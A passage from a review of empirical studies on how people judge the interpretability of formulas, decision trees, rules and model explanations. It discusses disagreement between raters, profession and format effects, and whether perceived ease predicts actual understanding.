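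The packing study can partly separate differences between people from randomness in individual answers, because each person judged more than 20 pairs. Pegler and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each participant a weight for each property of a solution. A negative weight means that the person favours the simpler solution. For each property, the model estimates the average weight and how widely the weights vary between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, these two published figures can be used to calculate the share of people whose preference is opposite to the average. The researchers did not calculate this share.

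| Property | Average weight | Standard deviation between people | Share with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from the greedy solution | −0.314 | 0.287 | 14% |
| Unusual bin contents | −0.234 | 0.360 | 26% |
| Visual disorder | −0.371 | 0.250 | 7% |
| Departure from a diagonal (control) | −0.031 | 0.243 | 45% |

About one person in four leaned towards solutions with unusual bin contents. The average weight for bin contents is 0.65 standard deviations below zero (0.234 divided by 0.360), which puts 26 per cent of a normal distribution above zero. Almost everybody preferred a tidy display. If the three weights vary independently, only about 60 per cent of people favour the simpler solution on all three properties.

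On average, people were indifferent to the control property, how closely the dots followed a diagonal, but their individual weights for it varied about as much as their weights for visual disorder. An average near zero can therefore come from two groups whose opposite preferences cancel out.

In the packing data, differences of this kind matter as much as the preferences people share. The shared weights explained 8.3 per cent of the variation, and differences between participants explained another 11.8 per cent. Going by the standard deviations, about a fifth of that 11.8 per cent comes from a habit of favouring one side of the screen. Most of the rest, around 9 per cent of the variation, comes from people giving different weights to the same properties.

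These shares are rough, because Pegler and colleagues give no margins of error for the standard deviations, and 73 people is a small sample for estimating the tails of a distribution. Many of the people on the opposite side of zero are also close to it, and would seem indifferent rather than contrary. For bin contents, 26 per cent of people would have a weight above zero, but only about 18 per cent would have one above 0.1. The participants were members of the public judging packing solutions, and people with scientific training may vary less, or differently, when they judge formulas.

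### Finance professionals and AI researchers

Any lasting differences between people may come partly from their work. Lumadjeng and colleagues looked for this in their August 2026 study of financial models. They compared 14 respondents who worked in finance or risk, three of whom also did AI research, with 20 who were only AI researchers. The other two of the 36 respondents had neither background.

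Respondents saw a loan-default model and a fraud model, each in four forms. The loan model looked like this:

- The formula multiplied seven features together, each raised to a power such as 1.92 or −0.12.
- The directional rule listed the seven features and whether a high or low value of each pointed to default.
- The scorecard gave 1 to 5 points for each condition and flagged a loan at 11 points out of 17.
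- The tally counted the conditions and flagged a loan if at least six of the seven held.

For each model, respondents chose the form they would prefer for practical use. The study reports the percentages, and the counts are calculated from them, assuming everyone made both choices.

| Preferred form | Finance and risk (28 choices) | AI researchers (40 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 16 (57%) | 7 (18%) |
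| Scorecard or tally | 8 (29%) | 29 (72%) |
| Formula | 4 (14%) | 4 (10%) |

The gap is probably real, despite the small sample. Each person chose twice, so the 68 choices are not independent. But even if everyone had made the same choice both times, leaving only 34 independent choices, a difference this large in support for the directional rule would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

Participants were not asked for their reasons, but the AI researchers may have favoured the scorecard and the tally because each gave a threshold, while the directional rule did not specify how many conditions had to hold. People who build classifiers may want a rule they can apply exactly, and people who explain decisions to customers may care more about a sentence they can say aloud. Familiarity does not explain the result, because lenders already use scorecards and tallies, yet the AI researchers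 were the ones who favoured them.

Misunderstanding is also an unlikely cause, because respondents answered almost all questions correctly when asked how a given condition affected the prediction. The ease ratings favoured the simplified forms of both models, but they cover the whole sample rather than each profession, so the two groups may have agreed about ease while wanting different things from a model. Lumadjeng and colleagues describe the assessment as exploratory, and it recorded stated preferences rather than behaviour at work.

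Profession accounts for only part of the disagreement. Two choices drawn at random, one from each group, match 32 per cent of the time, counting the scorecard and the tally as one option. Two choices from the finance group match 43 per cent of the time, and two from the AI researchers 57 per cent. A separate measure for each profession would therefore still be wrong for many people in that profession.

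A shared measure would also depend on the mix of respondents. The scorecard and the tally together received 54 per cent of all 68 choices, largely because there were more AI researchers. A sample from a bank's risk department would have favoured the directional rule. Researchers who collect judgements from their colleagues may therefore end up with a measure that suits that group.

### Ratings of explanations

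People agree even less when they rate explanations of a model. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about the parts of a neural network, such as which parts respond to pictures of dogs. They tested it on an image generator and an image classifier. For each network, nine people rated the system's answers from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including comprehensibility.

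The ratings had almost no reliability. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the items rated, averaged 0.066 for the generator and 0.060 for the classifier. For comprehensibility alone, it was 0.046 and 0.030. Two raters gave the same score 32 per cent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was slightly below zero, so they agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

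Chouman and colleagues attribute this to experts applying a stricter standard than beginners, and think the raters otherwise agree about which answers are better. Experts did give lower scores. For comprehensibility, they averaged 3.75 and 3.69 on the two networks, while beginners averaged 4.08 and 4.48.

These gaps between levels of expertise are too small to explain the disagreement. The published agreement rates put a lower limit on how much two raters typically differed. If there were equal numbers of raters at each level, the gaps therefore account for at most about 6 per cent of the disagreement about comprehensibility, measured as variance, for the generator and 15 per cent for the classifier. Removing the gaps would raise the intraclass correlations only to about 0.05 for the generator and 0.035 for the classifier.

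There is also little sign that people with different standards rank things in the same order. Chouman and colleagues cite Kendall's W values of 0.260 and 0.083 as evidence that they do. Kendall's W measures how far several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. With nine raters, these values correspond to average correlations between two people's rankings of about 0.17 and −0.03. The rankings were also of the seven criteria (whether coherence scored higher than usefulness, for instance), not of the answers themselves. Chouman and colleagues add that every group gave its highest scores to coherence and specificity, but beginners rated the classifier's answers highest for comprehensibility and correctness.

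A more likely explanation is that the answers were too similar. They all came from one system, and the average rating was around 4 out of 5. When the items hardly differ, most of the variation in ratings comes from the raters, so the intraclass correlation is low even if the raters are careful.

Other studies of explanations give other reasons for disagreement. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports an experiment that also appears in Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Participants ranked three versions of a text explaining why a fact-checking model was uncertain. Agreement between participants, measured by Kendall's W, was moderate to low, which the researchers attributed to the complexity of the task and to individual differences in how people perceived the information. For helpfulness,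 the three versions had average ranks of 1.87, 1.89 and 2.03. If everyone had ranked them in the same order, the averages would have been 1, 2 and 3.

*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020) also found low agreement when annotators ranked explanations. It suggests that a difference of one place in a ranking can lower the agreement score, that some annotators tend to declare ties, and that the task may be too hard for people. The annotators disagreed most about the reference explanations, although these ranked best on nearly every criterion.

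People may also disagree because they have different readers in mind. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people who worked with AI to rate explanations of a factory robot's models, some meant for a developer and some for a factory worker. Their ratings were closer together for the developer's explanations, and the developer's position was more like their own. The explanations for the two roles were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but people may disagree in the same way when a question doesn't say who the reader is.

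None of these figures applies directly to formulas, trees or rules. An explanation is a text about a model, and people who rate it also react to its style, its length and whether they believe it. People judging a formula or a rule list see the model itself, and comparing two of them at least guarantees a difference to judge. The formula experiment (kappa 0.37) is therefore a better guide to how much people agree about whole models, though it is only one experiment, on an unusual selection of pairs.

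## How the task, the subject matter and the presentation change the judgement

Most participants in the studies so far judged models in a single setting. They might have chosen differently if they had needed the models for another task, known more or less about the subject, or seen the models displayed another way. This matters because people will often apply an interpretability measure to tasks, readers and displays that differ from those in its training data.

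### Predicting, checking and explaining

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision trees, rules and decision tables in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with their outcomes so that exactly one entry applies to each case. The participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats. They classified new cases, checked whether a statement was consistent with a model, and decided whether two models were equivalent.

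As Piltaver and colleagues summarise the results, the students answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables than with trees or rules. Logical questions, such as checking a statement, were considerably harder than classifying a case. The experiment provided only limited support for the idea that the best format depends on the task.

The best format for writing a model may differ from the best format for reading one. In *An empirical investigation comparing IF-THEN rules and decision tables* (1993), thirty undergraduates learned to write both formats over eight weeks. After four weeks, their tables covered the cases more consistently than their rules did. After eight weeks, their rules were more complete and more correct than their tables, although they preferred tables and thought them easier.

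The most detailed evidence on tasks covers only classification trees. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 69 people, 52 of whom answered all 98 questions. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds.

| Task | What respondents did | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Found the class that the tree gives an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
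| Explain | Said which properties must change, must stay or don't matter if the animal is to land in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Found a property that is rare in a class, such as being flightless among birds | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Explaining took longest, partly because it needed more clicks. Data-mining experts and students did equally well at validating, but experts got 89 per cent of the discovery questions right and students 64 per cent.

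Question depth, or how far down the tree people had to go to find the answer, slowed them the most. In the classification task, greater depth significantly increased answering time in 13 of 18 tests and perceived difficulty in 16 of 18. Extra leaves had little effect if the answer was near the top of the tree. They had more effect in the validating and discovering tasks, because people had to read more of the tree.

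When respondents rated whole trees without a task, however, the number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with the average rating across 11 trees. Choosing a tree by these ratings can give the wrong one for a particular job. For example, a balanced tree with four leaves takes two questions to classify any case. A chain of nine questions has ten leaves, but if the first question settles 90 per cent of cases, the average case needs at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 questions. The ten-leaf tree is then slightly quicker for classifying typical cases, but anyone looking for something unusual in it has nine questions to read instead of three.

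Piltaver and colleagues proposed metrics that can give more weight to the leaves that most cases reach. With this weighting, the better metric correlated with the ratings at 0.94. This was no improvement on counting leaves, perhaps because people who rate a whole tree are not thinking about typical cases.

No participant in either experiment had to find a mistake in a model or defend a decision to the person it affects. The validating and explaining tasks came closest, and their results show that the same tree can be easy to use for one purpose and hard for another. But they don't show whether knowing the purpose would change which of two trees people choose.

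### Longer models that people find more convincing

Several reports describe people who prefer longer models. Lage and colleagues took their example of doctors who preferred longer decision trees from the computer scientist Nada Lavrač. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) describes two similar cases. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that showed a weight for every attribute. In 2003, Gamberger and Lavrač added "supporting factors" to rules. These were attributes that the rules didn't need but that also differed between the classes, and medical experts found the rules more plausible with them.

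Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish plausibility from comprehensibility. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. An earlier study of rules about cities shows the difference. People gave high ratings to a rule that predicted a high quality of living for cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics, and low ratings to one that predicted it for cities with at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. Both rules are easy to apply, but only having hosted the Olympics resembles a reason for a high quality of living.

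To test the effect of length, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed online workers pairs of rules, usually a short one and a long one that applied to a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classed a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the long rule did so if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. Workers rated which rule was more plausible on a five-point scale. The instructions defined "plausible" as seeming reasonable, probable or believable, and told workers they need not check whether the rules were correct.

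The table gives the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the difference in rule length and the preference. A positive value means that people favoured longer rules. In a follow-up, a second group of workers first had to show that they understood the logical meaning of "and". Fürnkranz and colleagues report this group's correlations only for cities and mushrooms, the two subjects on which the first group had favoured longer rules.

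| Subject | Pairs | Judgements | Correlation | Correlation in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | not reported |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Rule length made no clear difference for traffic or films. The follow-up tested whether some people misread "and". In ordinary English, an invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues, so a reader might think that a rule with more conditions covers more cases. In the follow-up, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but mostly remained for mushrooms.

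Misreading may not fully explain the result for cities, because the new test also changed who took part. It raised the share of workers who failed the entry quiz from 11 to 31 per cent for cities, and from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms. Those who passed may have differed from the original workers in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

Fürnkranz and colleagues relate the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy, in which people think a detailed description is more probable than a more general one that includes it. In the classic example, most people think a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But a preference for longer rules need not be a fallacy. The extra conditions are in the "if" part of the rule, and a mushroom that meets four conditions can be more likely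 to be edible than one that meets only one of them. The researchers had mostly matched the rules for reliability, but the workers didn't know that.

### Counterexamples to size, or answers to another question

These results are evidence against using size as a proxy for plausibility. They provide little evidence about whether size predicts how easy a model is to read or apply, because someone can find the anise rule easier to apply and still believe the longer one. The doctors who complained that rules were too short also seem to have been objecting to missing evidence rather than to difficult reading. Kononenko's experts preferred a different kind of explanation, so they were not simply choosing between a short tree and a long one.

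A 2011 experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson is a more direct challenge because students compared how understandable models were. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students found larger models more comprehensible on the Labor dataset, whose subject they were expected to know, and smaller models more comprehensible on a dataset about contact lenses, a subject they were not expected to know. Allahyari and Lavesson suggested that extra steps and attributes may help readers who know the subject by showing more of the reasoning.

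Familiarity alone can't reverse the preference. The animals in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues were familiar to everyone, yet over 90 per cent of respondents found a tree with 4 leaves more comprehensible than one with 10. The models in the 2011 experiment also came from six learning algorithms, so the larger ones may have differed from the smaller ones in more than size. Reported sample sizes for the experiment also differ, with Piltaver and colleagues giving 50 students and Fürnkranz and colleagues giving 100.

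Size therefore remains a reasonable proxy for ease among small trees of the same kind, although the best proxy may vary between datasets. The evidence for longer models mainly shows that the wording of the question matters. When asked which model is "more interpretable", some people will choose the one they can follow and others the one they believe, so a program trained on their answers will learn a mixture of the two criteria.

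### Names, layout and format

Piltaver and colleagues also asked people to compare trees side by side. A score of 3 means the first option in the row is much more comprehensible, and 0 means the two are equally comprehensible.

| Comparison | Average score |
|---|---|
| A coloured diagram rather than plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves rather than 10 | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names rather than meaningless ones | 1.54 |
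| A coloured diagram rather than a plainer one | 1.1 |
| Branches arranged by depth rather than at random | 0.56 |

Drawing the tree as a diagram made more difference than removing six of its ten leaves, but a proxy that counts leaves, nodes or levels would detect only the removal. Each average comes from a single question, so the exact order is uncertain.

Familiarity may have inflated some of the scores. Piltaver and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents were biased towards the coloured diagrams because they had already worked through dozens of questions with them. Each side-by-side comparison also paired a tree from the earlier tasks with a new one.

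An average can also hide disagreement about format. Respondents compared a nine-leaf tree that had three-way splits with a version that had only yes-or-no splits. About 42 per cent saw little or no difference. The rest had clear preferences, but were evenly divided between the two versions.

Information shown beside a model can also affect how plausible people find it. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated their film experiment, this time showing each rule's support (the number of films that met its conditions) and confidence (the share of those films for which its prediction was right). The correlation between confidence and plausibility rose from 0.00 to 0.24. Support made no difference, although it determines how far the confidence figure can be trusted. For example, one rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52 per cent) and its rival for 29 of 55 (53 per cent). The margin of error is about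 3 percentage points for the first figure and 13 for the second, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Format and layout also influenced judgements in two 2026 experiments, the study of financial models by Lumadjeng and colleagues and the packing study.

### One formula written in two ways

Formulas raise the problem of presentation in its purest form, because algebra can change how a formula looks without changing any of its outputs. An example comes from a 2022 competition between symbolic regression programs, which de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*, describe. The organisers generated data from a known formula and checked whether programs could recover it. One program returned a product instead of a sum:

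- the original sum: y = 0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1
- the product: y = 0.4(x₁ + 6.25)(x₂ − 3.75) + 10.375

The paper prints the last constant as 10.37. Multiplying out the brackets gives 0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 9.375, and adding 10.375 makes the constant 1, so the two formulas are the same function.

The product scores better than the sum on both proxies from the running example. It has 11 parts, while the sum has 15, and the survey-based score of Virgolin and colleagues is 74.4 for the product and 72.6 for the sum. People's choices would probably depend on what they wanted to know. The sum shows at once that the output is 1 when both inputs are zero, which takes some arithmetic to get from the product. But the product shows that x₁ has no effect when x₂ is 3.75, and that raising x₁ increases the output only when x₂ is above that value. A reader would have to rearrange the sum to see this.

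A measure trained on people's answers will usually score the sum and the product differently, because people judge the formula they see. The two would need the same score if interpretability depended only on the function. Scoring the written form is useful when the program will show users the formula in exactly that form, but it is misleading when researchers compare two programs, since one may score better only because it writes its formulas more neatly.

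One remedy is to convert every formula to a standard form before scoring it. The competition based its simplicity score on the size of each formula after automatic simplification. But de Franca and colleagues note that simplification can fail to recognise equal formulas, and that small errors in the constants can prevent terms from combining. No single standard form suits every formula. Multiplying out (x₁ + 1)¹⁰, for instance, produces eleven terms. Another remedy is to score a function by its easiest known form, which requires searching through the possible rewritings.

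### Order, anchoring and the other options

Judgements of models may also depend on numbers or examples that people saw earlier, an effect called anchoring. A formula with 15 parts might look simple after one with 60 and complicated after one with 5. Similarly, adding a third formula with three nested logarithms might make the nested logarithm in the running example look more reasonable compared with the long sum.

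There is little direct evidence on whether this happens with formulas, trees or rules. Kliegr (2017) analysed twenty cognitive biases that could affect how people understand rules learned from data, but tested only some of them in experiments. Most studies try to cancel order effects instead of measuring them. Piltaver and colleagues noticed in a trial of their survey that people improved with practice, so they gave each respondent the questions within a task in a different order. This keeps question order from biasing the average for any tree, but each person's answers still depend partly on the order they received.

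The entry quiz used by Fürnkranz and colleagues may have hidden another order effect. It showed pairs of rules that differed only in the order of their conditions, and the correct answer was to have no preference. Workers needed at least 70 per cent on the quiz to continue, and between 5 and 13 per cent failed in the main experiment. Some of those may have been careless, but others may have found one order more convincing. The experiment therefore can't show how much the order of conditions matters to ordinary readers.

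### An expert's verdict on competing formulas

In the 2022 competition, M. S. Majumder, a specialist in infectious disease, also judged formulas for a real problem. The programs produced formulas to forecast COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state, and eight programs appear in the final ranking. For each formula, Majumder responded to the statement "I trust this model" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

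Besides the formula, the screen showed the name of the program, the accuracy and simplicity scores, a plot of the forecasts over time and a plot of predicted against actual values, according to *SRBench++*, a later account of the same contest by De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues. A high rating could therefore mean that the formula was easy to follow, that it made epidemiological sense, or simply that the curve fitted well. The expert looked at the formula only when it was a reasonable size, so trust in the longest formulas must have rested mostly on the plots and scores.

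The organisers then combined trust, accuracy and simplicity using a harmonic mean, which is three divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. The lowest score has the most influence on this mean, so scores of 5, 5 and 1 give 2.1, compared with an ordinary mean of 3.7. Accuracy and simplicity could also count twice, once directly and once through their effect on the expert's trust.

A program called uDSR won with a combined score of 5.75, and the last-placed program scored 2.72. For deaths, uDSR produced a fairly simple linear formula with one interaction, the product of two inputs. The published ranking gives only combined scores, so it doesn't show whether the expert trusted uDSR's formulas most.

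De Franca and colleagues write that even an expert must first decide what counts as interpretable, and that judging formulas one after another can distort the results if that standard is still forming. Pairwise comparisons would have helped, but their number grows with the square of the number of formulas. Eight formulas make 28 pairs, or 84 for the three quantities that the programs had to forecast. They also call expert ratings "snapshot" evaluations, because researchers can recompute accuracy and size for every new program but can't so easily bring back the same expert in the same frame of mind.

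## Whether a model judged easier to understand is understood better

People can consistently agree that a model is easier to understand and still all misread it. Suppose a class unanimously judges the nested logarithm, y = x₂ × ln(ln x₁), easier to understand than the long sum because it is shorter. If a teacher then asks what happens to y when x₂ rises, every student might answer that y rises too, forgetting that y falls when x₁ is between 1 and e because ln(ln x₁) is negative there. The class would probably make the same choice and the same mistake a week later.

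*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) found a real case of this in interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. The interviewees looked at curves showing how an applicant's predicted credit score would change if one fact about the applicant changed and the others stayed the same. All nine used the slope or shape of the curves to rank the facts by influence on the applicant's current score. The curves can't support such a ranking, because they show what the score would be at other values, not how much the current value contributed to it.

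### What would count as evidence

A judgement is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. To test whether people can validly judge how easy a model is to understand, researchers need the same people to rate each model's ease and to answer questions using it. Researchers can then compare across models, to see whether those with the best average ratings also produce the best average performance, and within each person, to see whether people do better with the models they rated easier.

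Comparing judgements with understanding within each person can give a different result from comparing them across models. If readers are evenly split over which of two formulas is easier, and each does better with the one they chose, judged ease is linked to understanding within each person, although the formulas may tie on average. A measure for one user needs only the link within that person, while a measure for everyone needs the link across models.

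The questions also have to be hard enough for performance to vary. In the finance study by Lumadjeng and colleagues, people answered nearly every question correctly with every form of the model, so their ease ratings had almost no difference in performance to predict.

Few studies of formulas, trees or rules meet these conditions. Much of the evidence comes instead from explanations of models too large to read.

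### Complexity, time and reported difficulty

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) came closest to the ideal design. It used decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules that the reader scans for the one that applies. The rules recommended food or medicines to aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation was correct, or worked out whether changing one input would change that answer. After each response, and before learning whether it was right, they rated how easy the rules were to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

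The researchers recruited 900 online workers for six experiments and analysed data from 367 of them. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. The table shows how much each addition to the rules raised reported difficulty and the response time for correct answers.

| Addition | Extra seconds (food / medicines) | Extra difficulty (food / medicines) |
|---|---|---|
| A new concept, defined from several conditions | 5.9 / 6.0 | 0.25 / 0.18 |
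| A term in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 / 2.4 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| A line | 1.0 / 1.2 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| A repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 / 1.9 | 0.07 / 0.06 |

New concepts added the most time and also raised the difficulty ratings most. The effect of repetition on time was small enough to be chance. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when each new concept had its own name and definition than when the same conditions appeared inside the rules. They also rated the named version as harder, so on this point their ratings were a better guide to speed than the intuition of the researchers, who had expected the named version to be faster.

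No kind of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed and the practice questions had removed the weakest participants. Difficulty therefore showed up in how long participants took to answer. The study is good evidence that ratings reflect effort, but it hardly tests whether they also reflect how often people make mistakes.

Differences between the tasks hint that people's difficulty ratings may track their accuracy. In the experiments on new concepts, checking a recommendation took about 16 seconds longer than predicting one, but people made fewer mistakes and rated it as barely harder. Questions about a changed input also took longer than prediction, and people made more mistakes on them and rated them as clearly harder. However, the answer formats differed between tasks, so the accuracy figures are not strictly comparable.

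Pay may also explain the link between satisfaction and response time. Lage and colleagues point out that online workers who finish sooner earn more per hour, so they may dislike rules that take longer to use. The link was weaker in an earlier version of the work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018). Each new concept added about 8 seconds to response time in one domain and 5 in the other, but satisfaction fell clearly only in the first.

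### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Someone who can follow a model quickly may still fail to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities with 3,800 online participants across four preregistered experiments. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. The model used either two or eight features, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the model's versions gave the same predictions for nearly all of them.

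In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted its output best. People who saw all eight coefficients predicted worst, worse even than people who saw none.

The last apartment in the test was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. Participants who saw the model's coefficients could in principle have spotted the reason, but they corrected the price less than those who saw only the prediction.

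The second experiment, with prices closer to the US median, gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote their own estimates before they saw the model, and visible coefficients no longer made a difference. The effect returned in the fourth, but mostly disappeared when participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients drew attention away from the apartment, and that in the first two experiments people may also have anchored on their own forecast of the model's output.

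These experiments recorded confidence rather than perceived ease. In the first, people were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, in the predictions of the visible two-feature model than in those of the hidden eight-feature model. They followed both models' predictions equally closely. In the second, confidence did not clearly differ.

These results make it hard to rely on a single performance score. The two-feature model with visible coefficients would come first in a test of simulatability, but people would do better in a test of catching mistakes if its coefficients were hidden, at least without a warning or a prior estimate.

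### Preferring the explanation that misleads

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared people's opinions of two kinds of explanation with how well they did. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI helped them by judging whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI explained its answer either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Its answers were wrong about a quarter of the time.

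Buçinca and colleagues asked a group of 183 people to predict what an AI would decide. They call this a proxy task because it stands in for real use. It still tests people, unlike a proxy computed from the model alone. In a second experiment, people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and its explanations.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making the decision |
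|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation most people trusted | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Correct when the AI erred, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

The preference reversed when people made their own decisions. They preferred the ingredient lists, but were more likely to accept the AI's mistakes when shown these lists. They also reported understanding the AI's recommendations equally well with both explanations, so their self-assessments did not reflect the difference in how likely they were to accept its mistakes.

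Overall accuracy hardly differed, because the AI was usually right. When its recommendation was correct, people answered correctly 81 per cent of the time if the explanation showed ingredients and 78 per cent if it showed similar meals. If these differences are real, similar meals are the better explanation only when the AI errs in more than about one case in six. That threshold is rough, because the 3-point gap could easily be chance, but even a good performance test can rank explanations differently depending on how reliable the model is.

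Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results. But a comparison of two explanations is only one test of whether preference and performance differ, so it shows that they can differ but not how often they do.

In a smaller study by the same researchers, however, eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, like the people who had only predicted the AI's decisions. The researchers suspect that talking made participants pay closer attention. If so, pairwise comparisons of formulas have a similar weakness, because they require people to study two models more carefully than a busy user would study either one.

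### Ratings and correct predictions

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) looked for a link between ratings and performance on individual answers. Their 32 undergraduates worked with neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as above or below $50,000. In one test, students saw an input, the network's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this first without explanations and then with them, so the researchers could isolate what the explanations added. In the second round, they also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the network's output.

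Students who gave a higher rating were not clearly more likely to predict correctly. The change in accuracy associated with a rating of 5 instead of 4 had a 95 per cent interval of −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points for reviews and −2.6 to +5.3 points for incomes.

The intervals are too wide for this result to prove that ratings are useless, though people sometimes cite it as proof. If the true figure were at the top of the range, an explanation rated 7 would be associated with roughly 30 points more accuracy than one rated 1. Hase and Bansal write that they have not shown there is no association.

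The averages for the study's five explanation methods are also mixed. LIME, which approximates the network near one input with a simple weighted sum, had the highest ratings on both the income and review data. Across the study's two prediction tests, it raised accuracy by 11 points for incomes but only 1 point for reviews. A combination of the other four methods had the second-highest ratings on both, but its gains of 4 points for reviews and 0.3 for incomes were indistinguishable from zero.

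Researchers still use this before-and-after design. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies it to explanations that language models give of their own behaviour. Both people and language models make the predictions.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

People do sometimes perform better with the model they say is easier to use. In the 25-person study in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, participants answered more questions correctly with the new kind of model than with one that used heatmaps, found it easier to use and felt more confident. But they always saw the new model first, and they saw the heatmap model with only one dataset, so the order or the data may have contributed to these differences.

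In the main experiment by Xuan and colleagues, from September 2026, performance changed a great deal while perceived ease barely changed. Each of the 316 participants studied one of two kinds of chart about a credit model. A contributions chart shows how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered the score, and the other kind used the curves from the interviews. Some participants had only the chart, while others could also question a chatbot, which told them when the chart couldn't answer their question and then showed them a chart that could.

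Everyone then took a test, without the chatbot, on new applicants. Four of the ten questions could be answered from the chart. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| | Contributions, chart alone | Contributions, after chatbot | Curves, chart alone | Curves, after chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions correct | 49.3% | 76.0% | 40.1% | 72.0% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 28.7% | 65.7% | 16.4% | 60.6% |

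The totals for the contributions chart don't quite fit the study's other figures. People with the chart alone got 67.6 per cent of the answerable questions right, which implies a total of 44 per cent rather than 49. The corresponding total after using the chatbot would be 72 per cent rather than 76. The gain is about 27 points either way.

Participants also rated how easy the chart was to understand. Those who had used the chatbot gave slightly higher ratings, but the difference was not significant for either chart. People who misread a chart apparently found it about as easy as people who had learned its limits. Each group had only 51 to 54 members, so the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about half a standard deviation.

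The experiment also gives reason to doubt many performance tests. If it had included only answerable questions, people with the contributions chart alone would have scored 68 per cent, and the results would not have revealed how much they were inferring beyond what the chart showed.

People can trust a model less when they understand it better. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) report a series of studies in which 818 non-experts looked at charts explaining biased models, such as ones that approved or refused loans. The better people understood these models, the less they trusted them, mainly because they noticed the bias. Changing the chart to make the bias less noticeable raised trust, although the model was as biased as before.

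People can also become less confident in their understanding for a good reason. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a workshop in which 13 people used a tool that displays a language model's intermediate guesses at the next word. The people who had been most confident at the start that they could explain how such models produce text became less confident. The researchers interpret this as a healthy correction, because the same people were making competent observations. With so few participants, the drop could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the second time.

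### Which signal should train a measure

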